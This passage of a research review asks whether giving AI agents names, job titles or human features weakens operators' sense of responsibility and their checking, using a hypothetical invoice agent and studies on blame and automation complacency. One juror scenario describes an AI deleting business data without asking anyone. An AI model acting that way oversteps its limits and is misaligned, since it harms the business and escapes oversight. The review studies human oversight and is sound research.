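# Does anthropomorphic design weaken human operators' sense of responsibility for oversight?

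## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Anthropomorphic (humanlike) design means giving a machine human features such as a face, a voice, a name, first-person speech or a job title. Robot designers have long done this, and firms now do it with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and act on other software or on the world. Often a person still has the job of watching, checking or approving the machine's work. Researchers in psychology, robotics and management have asked whether the human features make that person feel less responsible for the outcome and check less carefully.

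Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, invented an example that fits the question well. A mid-sized firm's finance department has an AI agent called Heath Ledger. The agent has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews, and the team's workflow chart lists it as responsible for incoming invoices. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor, amount and due date, matches them to a purchase order and drafts a short memo on any discrepancies. For routine cases, it also prepares a summary, links to the documents and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. A human manager must sign off before any money leaves the firm. The example is realistic, as Wiles and colleagues note that the bank BNY Mellon reports having "digital employees" on its payments team.

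The packet might contain a mistake. Say a supplier's invoice is for $84,000 but the purchase order is for $48,000. The memo lists them as a match, and the packet includes a recommendation to approve. The manager could open the order with one click, but she has forty packets to clear that afternoon and approves the payment without looking at the order. The firm overpays by $36,000. Would she have opened the order if the packet had come from "the invoice-matching tool"?

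### The machine and the person

Robots can have a humanlike body with a head, arms and a face, while software is mostly made humanlike through a name, a portrait, a voice and a way of talking. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, examined 395 outputs from chatbots and similar systems and found 19 types of humanlike wording. First-person pronouns and self-naming ("I'm Pi") are the most obvious. Another type, wording that suggests the system can answer for its own actions, matters more to someone in the manager's position. One Bing Chat reply in the collection opens with "Sorry! That's on me". A memo in that style would accept the blame in words, though the software has no way to repay the $36,000.

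These features can change each other's effects. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes tests in which nonverbal cues, such as typing indicators and delayed replies, made a chatbot seem less human when used alone but more human when the chatbot also had a conversational style or an identity cue such as a name. So a result for one cue may not hold for another.

Role framing means describing the same machine as a tool, a teammate or an employee. In the Heath Ledger example, the firm has also given the agent a set of tasks and some authority to act. A comparison between that firm and one using a plain invoice tool would therefore involve different amounts of authority as well as different labels. Experiments are useful here because they can keep the work identical and change only the description.

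Giving a machine human features is also different from getting people to see it as human. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, call the designer's part "anthropomimesis" and keep "anthropomorphism" for what the user perceives. They expect that adding human features will usually make people see a machine as more human. But too many human features can look fake, and people also see human qualities in machines that have hardly any. A review they cite, covering 57 studies, found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, and the most common practice was to give no definition.

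The manager is the operator, the person who watches, checks or approves what a machine does and can step in. Her firm has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the system's actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use that phrase more broadly, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong. They warn that a bad arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

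### Four things that go by the name of responsibility

Was the manager responsible for the $36,000? Studies ask versions of this question that have different answers.

Felt responsibility is how far operators regard the outcome as theirs to answer for. Researchers can measure it by asking them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. The experiment varied how many actions people could choose from, not how humanlike the drone was. It usefully asked about control, blame and punishment in separate questions. However, people gave their ratings after a crash, and oversight depends on how responsible operators feel earlier, while they can still check the system's work and prevent a loss. A rating given afterward may also be partly an excuse.

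Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews it in people using computers. People can feel in control when they are not, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out, and can fail to feel in control when they are a central cause of what happens. The manager might feel full control over her click but none over the match between invoice and order, which the software made before she saw either. *Sense of agency in joint action* calls this feeling a necessary condition for personal liability. That seems too strong for the payments case, since the firm can hold her liable whatever she felt, but it does explain why psychologists who care about responsibility put so much effort into measuring the feeling of control.

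Attributed blame is the share of fault that people assign to the operator, the machine or others after a failure. Both onlookers and the operator can assign it. Emma Wiles says in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* that if you call your spreadsheet Steve, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". How researchers ask about blame makes a difference. Wiles and colleagues had managers divide 100 points of responsibility, so giving more to the AI system meant giving less to somebody else. Faas and colleagues used a separate scale for each party, which lets people blame the machine heavily without blaming themselves any less.

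Accountability means actually having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adopts the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The agent Heath Ledger doesn't meet the last condition. It has performance reviews, but nothing can happen to it after a bad one. As one manager told Wiles and colleagues, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". Accountability therefore stays with people and the firm even if everyone in the office blames the agent. Wiles and colleagues call the resulting gap an "accountability wedge".

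That may not be fair to the operator. According to *Owning Decisions*, philosophers usually hold someone accountable only if she knows what she is doing and has control over it. An operator who barely controlled the system but takes the blame anyway is what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a related tension, in which a person formally owns a judgment whose substance came largely from an AI system. The manager had a real chance to catch the error with forty packets and a working link to the order, but she would not have had one with four hundred packets an hour, even though her signature would look the same.

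### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

Vigilance is sustained attention to a machine's work, and researchers measure it by counting checks made or errors caught, or by tracking gaze. It can vary independently of all four kinds of responsibility. A manager may feel that she must answer for every payment and still approve one without checking it because she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests for permission. Another manager may think any mistake would be Heath Ledger's and still open every order because the auditors insist on it.

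The quality of oversight is also hard to judge from outside. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one user described asking an agent to implement something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the generated code. A researcher counting clicks would class that user as active. The interviews found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight. Counting the errors a user catches is more reliable, but the researcher has to know where the errors are, usually by planting them.

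People also lapse when they supervise machines with no human features. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. After two hundred correct packets, for example, the manager stops opening purchase orders and never sees the $48,000. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Most finance departments work under these conditions.

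Automation bias is following a machine's output even though other available evidence shows it is wrong. Here the manager does open the order, sees $48,000, assumes the software picked up a later amendment, and approves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, uses a wider formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers both following a wrong recommendation (a commission error) and failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). Omission errors are difficult to tell apart from complacency. Both lapses are familiar from older automation such as autopilots. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* reports that automated systems can reduce how often people cross-check information, and that users sometimes favour a system's wrong suggestion over contradictory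 human expertise. A manager who misses an error in Heath Ledger's work might therefore have missed it in the plain tool's work too.

### The chain behind a "yes"

For humanlike design to weaken oversight by weakening responsibility, four links have to hold.

1. The humanlike cue makes the operator see a mind. Mind perception means seeing a thing as able to plan and act, or to sense and feel. The name and the job title lead the manager to think of Heath Ledger as something that read the invoice and judged it.
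2. Because she sees a mind, she feels less responsible. There is now somebody else whose mistake it could be.
3. Because she feels less responsible, she checks less, and the purchase order stays closed.
4. Because she checks less, she misses more errors, including the one that costs $36,000.

Most studies test one link. A questionnaire on how human a chatbot seems measures only mind perception, while a monitoring task may count missed errors without measuring who felt responsible for them. Combining such results requires care, because even if all four links are real, the cue's overall effect on errors may be too small to notice. Suppose the cue shifts mind perception by 0.3 standard deviations, and each shift of one standard deviation at one stage shifts the next by 0.3. If the stages act only through one another, the cue's effect on missed errors is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008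 standard deviations. An experiment would need hundreds of thousands of participants to detect that.

A humanlike cue can also reduce checking without making people feel less responsible. DeVrio and colleagues note that human features often raise trust, so a manager who trusts Heath Ledger more may check less while feeling just as responsible. Wiles and colleagues propose that approving a tool's output feels like signing off on one's own work, while approving an employee's output feels like supervising someone else's. This could happen even if the manager doesn't think the AI has a mind. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Finding that people check a humanlike machine less would be important in itself, but a study has to measure both checking and felt responsibility in the same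 people to show that responsibility was the reason.

### Three comparisons

Much of the confusion in this area arises because researchers compare humanlike machines with different things. In a hypothetical example, a manager rates her responsibility for a payment from 0 to 100 in four versions of her job. She gives 90 when she matches the invoice to the order herself, 70 when a plain tool does the matching, 60 when a humanlike machine does it and 50 when a human clerk does it.

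Operators' sense of responsibility is ten points lower with Heath Ledger than with the plain tool. The two differ only in their human features, so this comparison tests the effect of anthropomorphic design. On these numbers, the design does weaken operators' sense of responsibility.

Responsibility is ten points higher with Heath Ledger than with the human clerk. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in written scenarios about bank loans: people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked beside an AI than to one who worked beside another human. This result compares machines with people. It does not show how responsibility changes when a machine is given a name and a job title, so it should not be read as reassurance about AI "employees".

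Operators' sense of responsibility is thirty points lower when they work with Heath Ledger than when they work alone. It is already twenty points lower with the plain tool, so anthropomorphic design can account for only the remaining ten.

If the plain tool also scored 60 and the other scores stayed the same, the comparisons with the clerk and with working alone would not change, but humanlike design would no longer have an effect.

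Studies that vary the machine's share of the work raise a similar difficulty. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which participants' sense of agency fell as automation increased. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports that ratings of human responsibility for a legal decision in a written scenario fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI's involvement went from low to high. Neither result is about faces or names. If a firm names its agent and gives it more work in the same month, a drop in the manager's sense of responsibility could come from either change.

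A clean test of design varies only the human features. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of one chatbot, combining a computer image or a human photo, a label ("bot#156") or a human name, and a machinelike or humanlike style of talking. It studied risk perception rather than oversight. An equivalent test for the payments case would give managers the same packets with the same planted errors and assign the name and job title at random. It would ask who feels responsible before anyone learns of a loss, and count the purchase orders opened and the errors caught.

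## Theories that predict less responsibility, and theories that predict more

Psychologists disagree about what a clean test of humanlike design would find. Four theories suggest that a name like Heath Ledger would make the manager feel less responsible or check less, and three suggest the opposite. Researchers developed most of these theories to explain how people treat one another, so applying them to a manager checking invoices requires an extra step, which is usually the weakest part of the argument.

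### Reasons to expect less responsibility

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people respond socially to computers, and summed up their experiments in the phrase "Media equal real life". People were polite to computers, for instance, and treated a computer with a female voice differently from one with a male voice. This became known as the "computers are social actors" theory. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, added that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", not because they mistake the machine for a person. If they are right, the first link in the chain, seeing a mind, isn't necessary. The manager could know that Heath Ledger is software and still treat its memo as a colleague's.

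*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) lists five cues that lead people to apply these rules, taken from earlier work by Steuer: natural language, interactivity, a human social role, human-sounding speech and humanlike physical features. More and stronger cues should make people rely more on human social rules. Heath Ledger has at least three of the cues, since it writes in ordinary English, answers messages and has a job. Hinds and colleagues started from the premise that people who work side by side normally share decisions. They reasoned that someone working with a humanlike robot will assume it shares more of her knowledge and will feel a closer kinship with it, so she will hand over more of the task and more of the responsibility.

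Under human social rules, equals share responsibility, but a boss answers for a subordinate's mistakes. Starting from the same theory, Gall and Stanton (2024) predicted in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* that people would blame a humanlike AI teammate more than a machinelike one if it outranked them, and less if it was their equal or subordinate. They based this on a study with written scenarios in which people blamed a boss more than an employee for a strategy the two had carried out together. By this reasoning, calling the agent an employee makes the manager its boss and should move blame towards her. The theory therefore predicts that human cues will lead people to apply human social rules, but it doesn't predict which rule they will apply.

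Mind perception theory is more specific about which features matter. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one mental capacity or one personal judgement. The 18 capacities fell into two groups, which they named experience (hunger, fear, pain and other feelings) and agency (planning, self-control, memory, thought and similar abilities). Agency here is something people see in others, unlike the sense of agency. One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22).

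According to *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, people credit robots with moderate agency but little capacity for experience. A job title or a memo that gives reasons should therefore make people more likely to blame Heath Ledger, because both suggest planning. A warm tone of voice, which suggests feeling, should have much less effect.

A correlation across 13 characters, ten of them living humans or animals, is weak evidence for a claim about invoice software. People can also blame the machine and still hold themselves responsible. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues) reports that people see more intention behind bad outcomes than good ones. So the manager might see a mind in the agent mainly after the firm has lost its $36,000, which is too late to affect whether she opened the purchase order.

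Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible because someone else could also act. It is a familiar explanation for why bystanders in a group are less likely to help in an emergency. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* sets out one traditional explanation for diffusion, which is that a second actor makes it unclear who caused the outcome. That would not explain much about a payment that carries the manager's signature.

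*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) proposes a mechanism that works even when everyone knows who did what. When someone about to act knows that another agent could act instead, she thinks about what the other might do. This interferes with choosing her own action and makes the choice feel less fluent, which weakens her feeling of control over the outcome. She also pays less attention to the outcome. In the paper's balloon-stopping game, players reported less control when a second player could have acted, even on turns when that player did nothing. *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) had also reported a weaker brain response to the outcome in such cases, which makes it harder to dismiss the lower ratings as excuses.

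Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues applied the model to machines in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*. They predicted that a robot that seems to act on intentions would lower a person's feeling of control, while a passive device with the same influence on the outcome would not. On this view, a face matters only if it makes the machine look more as if it is about to act.

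The model suits some oversight jobs better than others. A person watching a robot that may brake by itself is in much the same position as the balloon players. The manager is in a different position because she knows that Heath Ledger cannot release a payment. Deliberate teamwork may even strengthen the sense of agency. Ciardo and colleagues cite earlier research in which acting jointly did so, and *Social Agency as a continuum* describes a "we" agency in which the boundary between self and partner blurs. A firm that calls its agent a teammate might produce this "we" agency instead of weakening the operator's sense of agency.

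In their work on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock argued that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect others to evaluate their judgements. Wiles and colleagues use this to explain why labels might matter. In their account, a manager expects to answer for a tool's mistakes herself but expects an employee to answer for his own, so she checks the employee's work less. They also borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control that comes from initiative and information. The manager keeps the right to approve a payment, but once she stops opening purchase orders, the agent's recommendation in effect determines whether the payment is made.

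Wiles and colleagues add that the label should matter mainly where the firm has backed it up, for example by listing AI agents on its organisational chart. Otherwise, managers can dismiss it as talk. The theory also predicts that the label would lose most of its effect if the firm told the manager in advance that auditors would judge her personally for every missed error. However, Hinds and colleagues cite work suggesting that too much responsibility can make decision makers rigid.

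### Reasons to expect more

People tend to excuse those who had no choice. Nyilasy and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the mechanics took less blame than the executives who had pressured them. They argue that people similarly see an AI system as carrying out instructions within limits set by humans. That leaves the human teammate as the only one who could have questioned or overruled the decision, so responsibility shifts to the human. In their written scenarios, the AI's perceived lack of autonomy explained part of the extra responsibility that people assigned to a human working beside it, but how much mind people saw in the AI did not.

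Autonomy in this sense is freedom to choose, while agency in mind perception theory is the ability to plan. An AI agent could have one without the other. Suppose an agent reasons well about invoices but has to follow a fixed approval policy. People should put much of the blame for a mistake on the agent if they judge by its ability to plan, but on the manager if they judge by its freedom to choose.

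Under this theory, a human feature such as a name or a face would make the manager feel less responsible if it made the machine look free to choose, and would otherwise make no difference. A job title might well make the machine look free to choose. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their result reverses when a firm describes its AI as having broad delegated authority.

A supervisor's duty is a more direct reason to expect operators to feel more responsible. Organisations often hold supervisors responsible for what their subordinates do, and Hinds and colleagues cite research in which leaders felt more responsible for the task than others did. A manager who thinks of an agent named Heath Ledger as a junior colleague may feel that correcting its mistakes is part of her job. Yet Hinds and colleagues expected people to feel most responsible for a *machinelike* subordinate, because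 a tool such as a hammer or shovel has no will of its own and can't take responsibility. They argue that people feel more responsible when a machine ranks below them, but less so when it looks human. It is an empirical question which effect is stronger when an agent is both humanlike and junior.

*Only giving orders?* notes that responsibility in a hierarchy is often spread thinly between the people who make decisions and the people who carry them out. The manager's position is unusual because her subordinate in effect proposes the decision and she carries it out with a click.

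The remaining argument concerns attention more than responsibility. Waytz and colleagues point out that something with a mind can think about the person looking at it. People want others to think well of them, so they behave better when they feel watched. Even a picture of eyes can reduce cheating, and *Robots As Intentional Agents* reports similar effects when people perform a task in front of an audience. If an AI system seems to notice whether a manager opens the purchase order, she may open it more often. A humanlike face could therefore shift some blame to the machine and still make its operator more careful.

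Those findings are about honesty and generosity, however, and looking for errors is a different kind of good behaviour. Being considerate to a colleague can mean not going through his work line by line. Nass and Moon describe people being polite to computers, and a polite manager might feel that checking all of a computer's figures would be insulting. If so, feeling watched would lead her to check less thoroughly, out of consideration.

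### What a real colleague should do

If human features lower a manager's sense of responsibility by making an agent more like a person, then replacing the agent with a human clerk should lower it even further. This prediction is awkward for anyone who blames humanlikeness itself.

Hinds and colleagues could check this prediction because each of their 292 students collected parts with a man, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. On a scale from 1 to 7, felt responsibility averaged 5.02 beside the machinelike robot, 4.81 beside the man and 4.64 beside the humanlike robot. If the prediction were right, the average would have been lowest beside the man.

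The differences are too small to refute the theory. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap between the man and the humanlike robot runs from about 0.15 points below the robot to 0.49 points above it. The man may have lowered responsibility as much as the robot did, or slightly more, but he is unlikely to have lowered it much more, as a steady decline from machine to human would require.

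People did rely more on the partner's advice and give it more credit the more human it was. Reliance was almost unrelated to felt responsibility, with a correlation of −0.06. Humanlikeness may therefore affect whose advice people take without having much effect on what they feel responsible for.

Other experiments have mixed results. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took less responsibility alongside a human than alongside an AI, as the argument requires, but they didn't test a humanlike AI. Ciardo and colleagues found that a robot and a human reduced people's sense of control by similar amounts, while an air pump did not reduce it. This suggests a threshold, where making something more humanlike adds little once it counts as an agent. Such a threshold would be compatible with the diffusion theory, but it would also make names and faces fairly unimportant. Software that matches invoices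 and requests missing documents without being asked probably counts as an agent already, whatever the firm calls it. Wiles and colleagues found that in firms with AI agents on their organization charts, the "AI employee" label led people to catch fewer errors, with no comparable drop for a human employee.

A defender of the theory could reply that a real colleague differs from a humanlike machine in more than looks. A manager can question a human clerk, discipline him and expect him to remember how she treated him. He has his own reasons to be careful, and she has a familiar duty to supervise him. None of this applies to a machine with an employee's name, so the machine could weaken her sense of responsibility more than a person would. This reply is plausible and fits accountability theory well, but a defender who makes it must abandon the claim that people simply treat humanlike machines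 as they treat people, which was the original reason for expecting the effect.

The perceived-autonomy theory does not easily explain the results of the same experiment. A man has more freedom to choose than either robot, so the theory predicts that students working with him would feel less responsible than those working with robots. The averages were nearly equal, at 4.81 with the man and 4.83 with the robots. Perhaps autonomy matters mostly after a serious moral failure, as in the loan scenarios, and hardly at all when the task is collecting parts.

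The table gives each theory's prediction for an operator whose plain tool acquires human features while its work stays the same.

| Theory | Felt responsibility | Blame | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers are social actors | Lower beside an equal or a superior; possibly higher over a subordinate | More on a high-ranking machine, less on a low-ranking one | Less, if people rely on it as they would on a colleague |
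| Mind perception | No direct prediction | More on the machine, if the features suggest planning | No direct prediction |
| Diffusion of responsibility (Beyer's model) | Less feeling of control, if the machine could act instead | No direct prediction | Less attention to outcomes |
| Accountability | Lower, if the machine seems to be the one that must answer | More on the machine | Less |
| Perceived autonomy | Unchanged, unless the machine looks free to choose; then lower | Stays mainly on the operator, with the same exception | No direct prediction |
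| Supervisor's duty | Higher, if the machine ranks as a subordinate | More on the operator | More |
| Watching presence | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | More, unless politeness gets in the way |

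## Whom people blame in written scenarios

Much of the research on blame for machine failures uses invented mishaps. Participants read a short story or watch a video in which something goes wrong, then say how much each party is at fault. Researchers vary the story between participants, for example by giving the same machine a different name or more freedom to act. The method is cheap and lets researchers ask about injuries and deaths that they could never stage. It measures how much blame people assign to others, usually as onlookers.

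Some of these studies ask people to divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties, and others ask them to rate each party's blame on a separate scale. In both, the relevant result for oversight is whether people blame the operator less when the machine seems more human.

### How much the machine decides for itself

In 2019 Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked 164 people to read stories about workplace failures involving a human and a robot, and to divide the blame among the human, the robot and the environment. Participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, but blamed a robot under human control almost as little as the environment.

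Accounts of this experiment disagree about whether participants blamed the autonomous robot more than the human. According to NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* reports instead that the autonomous robot still received less blame than humans did. The original paper's abstract, printed below the press release, supports the second account. It says participants blamed the autonomous robot "almost as much" as humans, and that they generally blamed humans most, then robots, then the environment. Autonomy thus led participants to put substantial blame on the robot, but they still blamed the person monitoring it.

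In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 US residents a story about harm in medicine or in war and asked directly about the supervisor. The harm was caused by an AI program, a robot or a person, described as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". People held the supervisor more responsible, and thought the supervisor more deserving of punishment, when the machine was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. The opposite was true for everyone else connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer. People also blamed the machine itself more when it was autonomous, though this effect was very small. Having a body did not increase blame, since people held robots marginally less responsible than AI programs.

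Surgeons seem to keep much of the blame even after handing over most of the decisions. In the scenarios of *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, the surgeon was held responsible in 48.9% of answers when the surgeon made the main decisions throughout. When the robotic system made most or all of them, the figure was 39.5%, compared with 25.1% for the manufacturer and 21.3% for the hospital. At the intermediate level of autonomy, the manufacturer was held responsible in 63.4% of answers, but a technical malfunction harmed the patient in that scenario, so autonomy wasn't the only difference between the scenarios.

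McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found a similar shift in scenarios about vehicles and soldiers. People blamed the user of an autonomous vehicle less than a driver who caused the same harm, and they redirected blame to others as the human became less involved.

Readers may be right to judge this way. Someone with less control over a machine has less chance to prevent the harm, so it seems fair to blame her less. It would be a problem if giving the machine a name or a face shifted blame in the same way without changing the operator's control.

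### A label, a hobby and a drawing

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) used 24 stories about accidents and varied little more than what the machine in each story was called. In one story, a car-plant worker is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod impales him in the shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was. Each of the 145 participants rated eight accidents, four with a robot and four with a machine, on scales from 1 to 7.

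The robot label raised blame of the machine by 0.29 points. It also led people to credit the machine with more agency (planning and self-control), which accounted for part of the extra blame. But blame of the manager in charge of safety was only 0.03 points higher with the robot (95% interval from 0.08 points lower to 0.15 points higher), a fairly precise finding of no effect. A second study with 143 people repeated the result for the machine and found that the label did not make people credit it with feelings.

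These results are reassuring about operators, with two reservations. The label contained the word "autonomous", so it suggested freedom to act as well as something more humanlike than a machine. The stories also described the manager as "directly responsible" for employees' health and safety, which made it hard for readers to excuse the manager.

In a third study, 282 people read about an armed military robot that fired in unclear circumstances, after which a civilian girl died. When the description gave the robot more sophisticated abilities, participants blamed it more (3.53 versus 2.95). They blamed the commanding officer about the same (5.02 versus 5.03) and the technical operator who had deployed the robot slightly less (4.73 versus 4.90). The difference for the operator could easily be chance, but with groups of this size the data are also compatible with a true fall of about half a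 point, so it is still somewhat unclear whether a more sophisticated robot reduces the operator's blame.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) includes the closest case in this literature to the AI agent called Heath Ledger. In one experiment's scenarios, an AI system either put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Half the versions gave the vaccine system a personality. It was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, has a dog and counts Star Wars as his favourite film. The 163 participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The humanlike description raised the AI's average from 2.36 to 3.03 but did not lower the averages for the programmers, the company or the government, which all rose slightly, by amounts that could be chance.

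In Joo's next experiment, 101 participants read a story in which an AI system showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided 100 points among five parties. The party closest to an operator was a management team that made the final decisions on videos together with the algorithm.

| Party | Plain AI | AI called Tony |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| AI management team | 31.0 | 30.1 |
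| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Government | 11.2 | 11.1 |

Joo calls the company's lower share a sign of moral scapegoating, but the evidence for that is thin. Joo tested for a change in one direction only, despite having made no prediction about which party would benefit. In a two-sided test, neither the increase in the AI's share nor the decrease in the company's would reach the usual threshold for significance. Besides giving Tony a name and a guitar, the story also credited him with "situational awareness" and the ability to make intentional decisions, which amounts to telling readers that he has a mind.

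The management team's share of the blame barely changed, which fits what Dawtry and Callan found for managers. But with about fifty people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a drop of around eight points to a rise of six or seven. If naming the machine reduces anyone's blame in these stories, it seems to be the distant company's more than that of the people near the controls. That would matter to courts and regulators, but only indirectly to oversight.

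Pictures have produced less consistent results. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz told people about a runaway train in a coal mine that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Either a repairman, a robot or an AI system had to decide. A drawing showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid, but the text was the same for both.

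In the first experiment, with 633 people, readers of the neutrally worded version blamed the repairman more for diverting the train (47.9) than for leaving it alone (27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving it alone (31.4) than for diverting it (24.0). As with the repairman, they blamed the humanoid robot more for diverting the train, by 10.3 points, but the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

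A second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce the pattern, as readers blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for not acting. The pattern reappeared weakly in a third experiment with 423 people. The results for the AI system are hard to explain by appearance, because it had no humanlike body and people still blamed it much as they blamed the humanoid robot and the man. Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on the experiment, explicitly rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent. The story included no human supervisor whose share of the blame could have risen or fallen.

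In *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019), Van der Woerdt and Haselager summarise that work as showing that people blamed a mechanical robot much less, but the clearer difference was in which choice people blamed. Their own experiment kept the robot's looks the same and changed its behaviour. They showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at seven tasks. In one version of a video, a toy giraffe slips from the robot's hands on the way to a box. In the other, the robot grasps the toy properly and then throws it away.

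Blame averaged 1.55 out of 5 when the robot seemed unable to do the task and 2.04 when it seemed not to try. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for how much agency people saw in the robot, and also when they controlled for how predictable it seemed, so surprise may explain the result just as well as apparent laziness. People can blame a machine more or less depending on what it does, even when its appearance stays the same. Blame for the robot that threw its toys away was still in the lower part of the scale.

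### Blame that cannot stay with the machine

Most of these stories end badly, but Stuart and Kneer (2021) varied the ending in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. In their story, Jarvis spreads a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Many people then fall ill in a dry season, or heavy rain prevents any harm.

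The 513 participants blamed Jarvis much more when Jarvis knew the risk, and this knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. The robot received *less* blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once real harm has occurred, people sense the danger of letting responsible humans escape blame. The explanation is attractive, but they asked only about Jarvis, so it is unknown whether participants blamed the farming company more instead. The effect was also unexpected, and it was statistically significant only when the robot knew the risk, by a narrow margin (p = 0.047).

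In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment (one planned on record in advance) in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in stories such as one where an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors divided blame twice, which let the researchers track where it went. They first divided it among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI a share at least once. One of them gave it 65% because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

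The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In a story about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had all first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's 15 points to the company. Another divided them among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

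In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company, and in 48 of those, some went to the user. Much of this is expected, because removing one party and keeping the proportions raises everyone else's share. Compared with proportional shares, 26 of 95 answers still put extra blame on the user or the victim, including 16 that put it on the user. The user in these stories is whoever gave the AI its instructions, which is not quite the position of a manager approving an agent's invoices. But if the manager's colleagues blame Heath Ledger for the lost $36,000 and the firm then insists on blaming a person, some of that blame may shift to her, which would put her in something like Elish's moral crumple zone.

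Jurors who generally saw more mind in AI were hardly more inclined to blame it. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither was clearly different from zero. Joo had found correlations of 0.36 and 0.39 in a survey of 180 people. The two results may be compatible, because Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems people use every day. A person can think chatbots in general are mindless and still blame a particular one for deleting files without asking.

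### A bank employee with an AI partner

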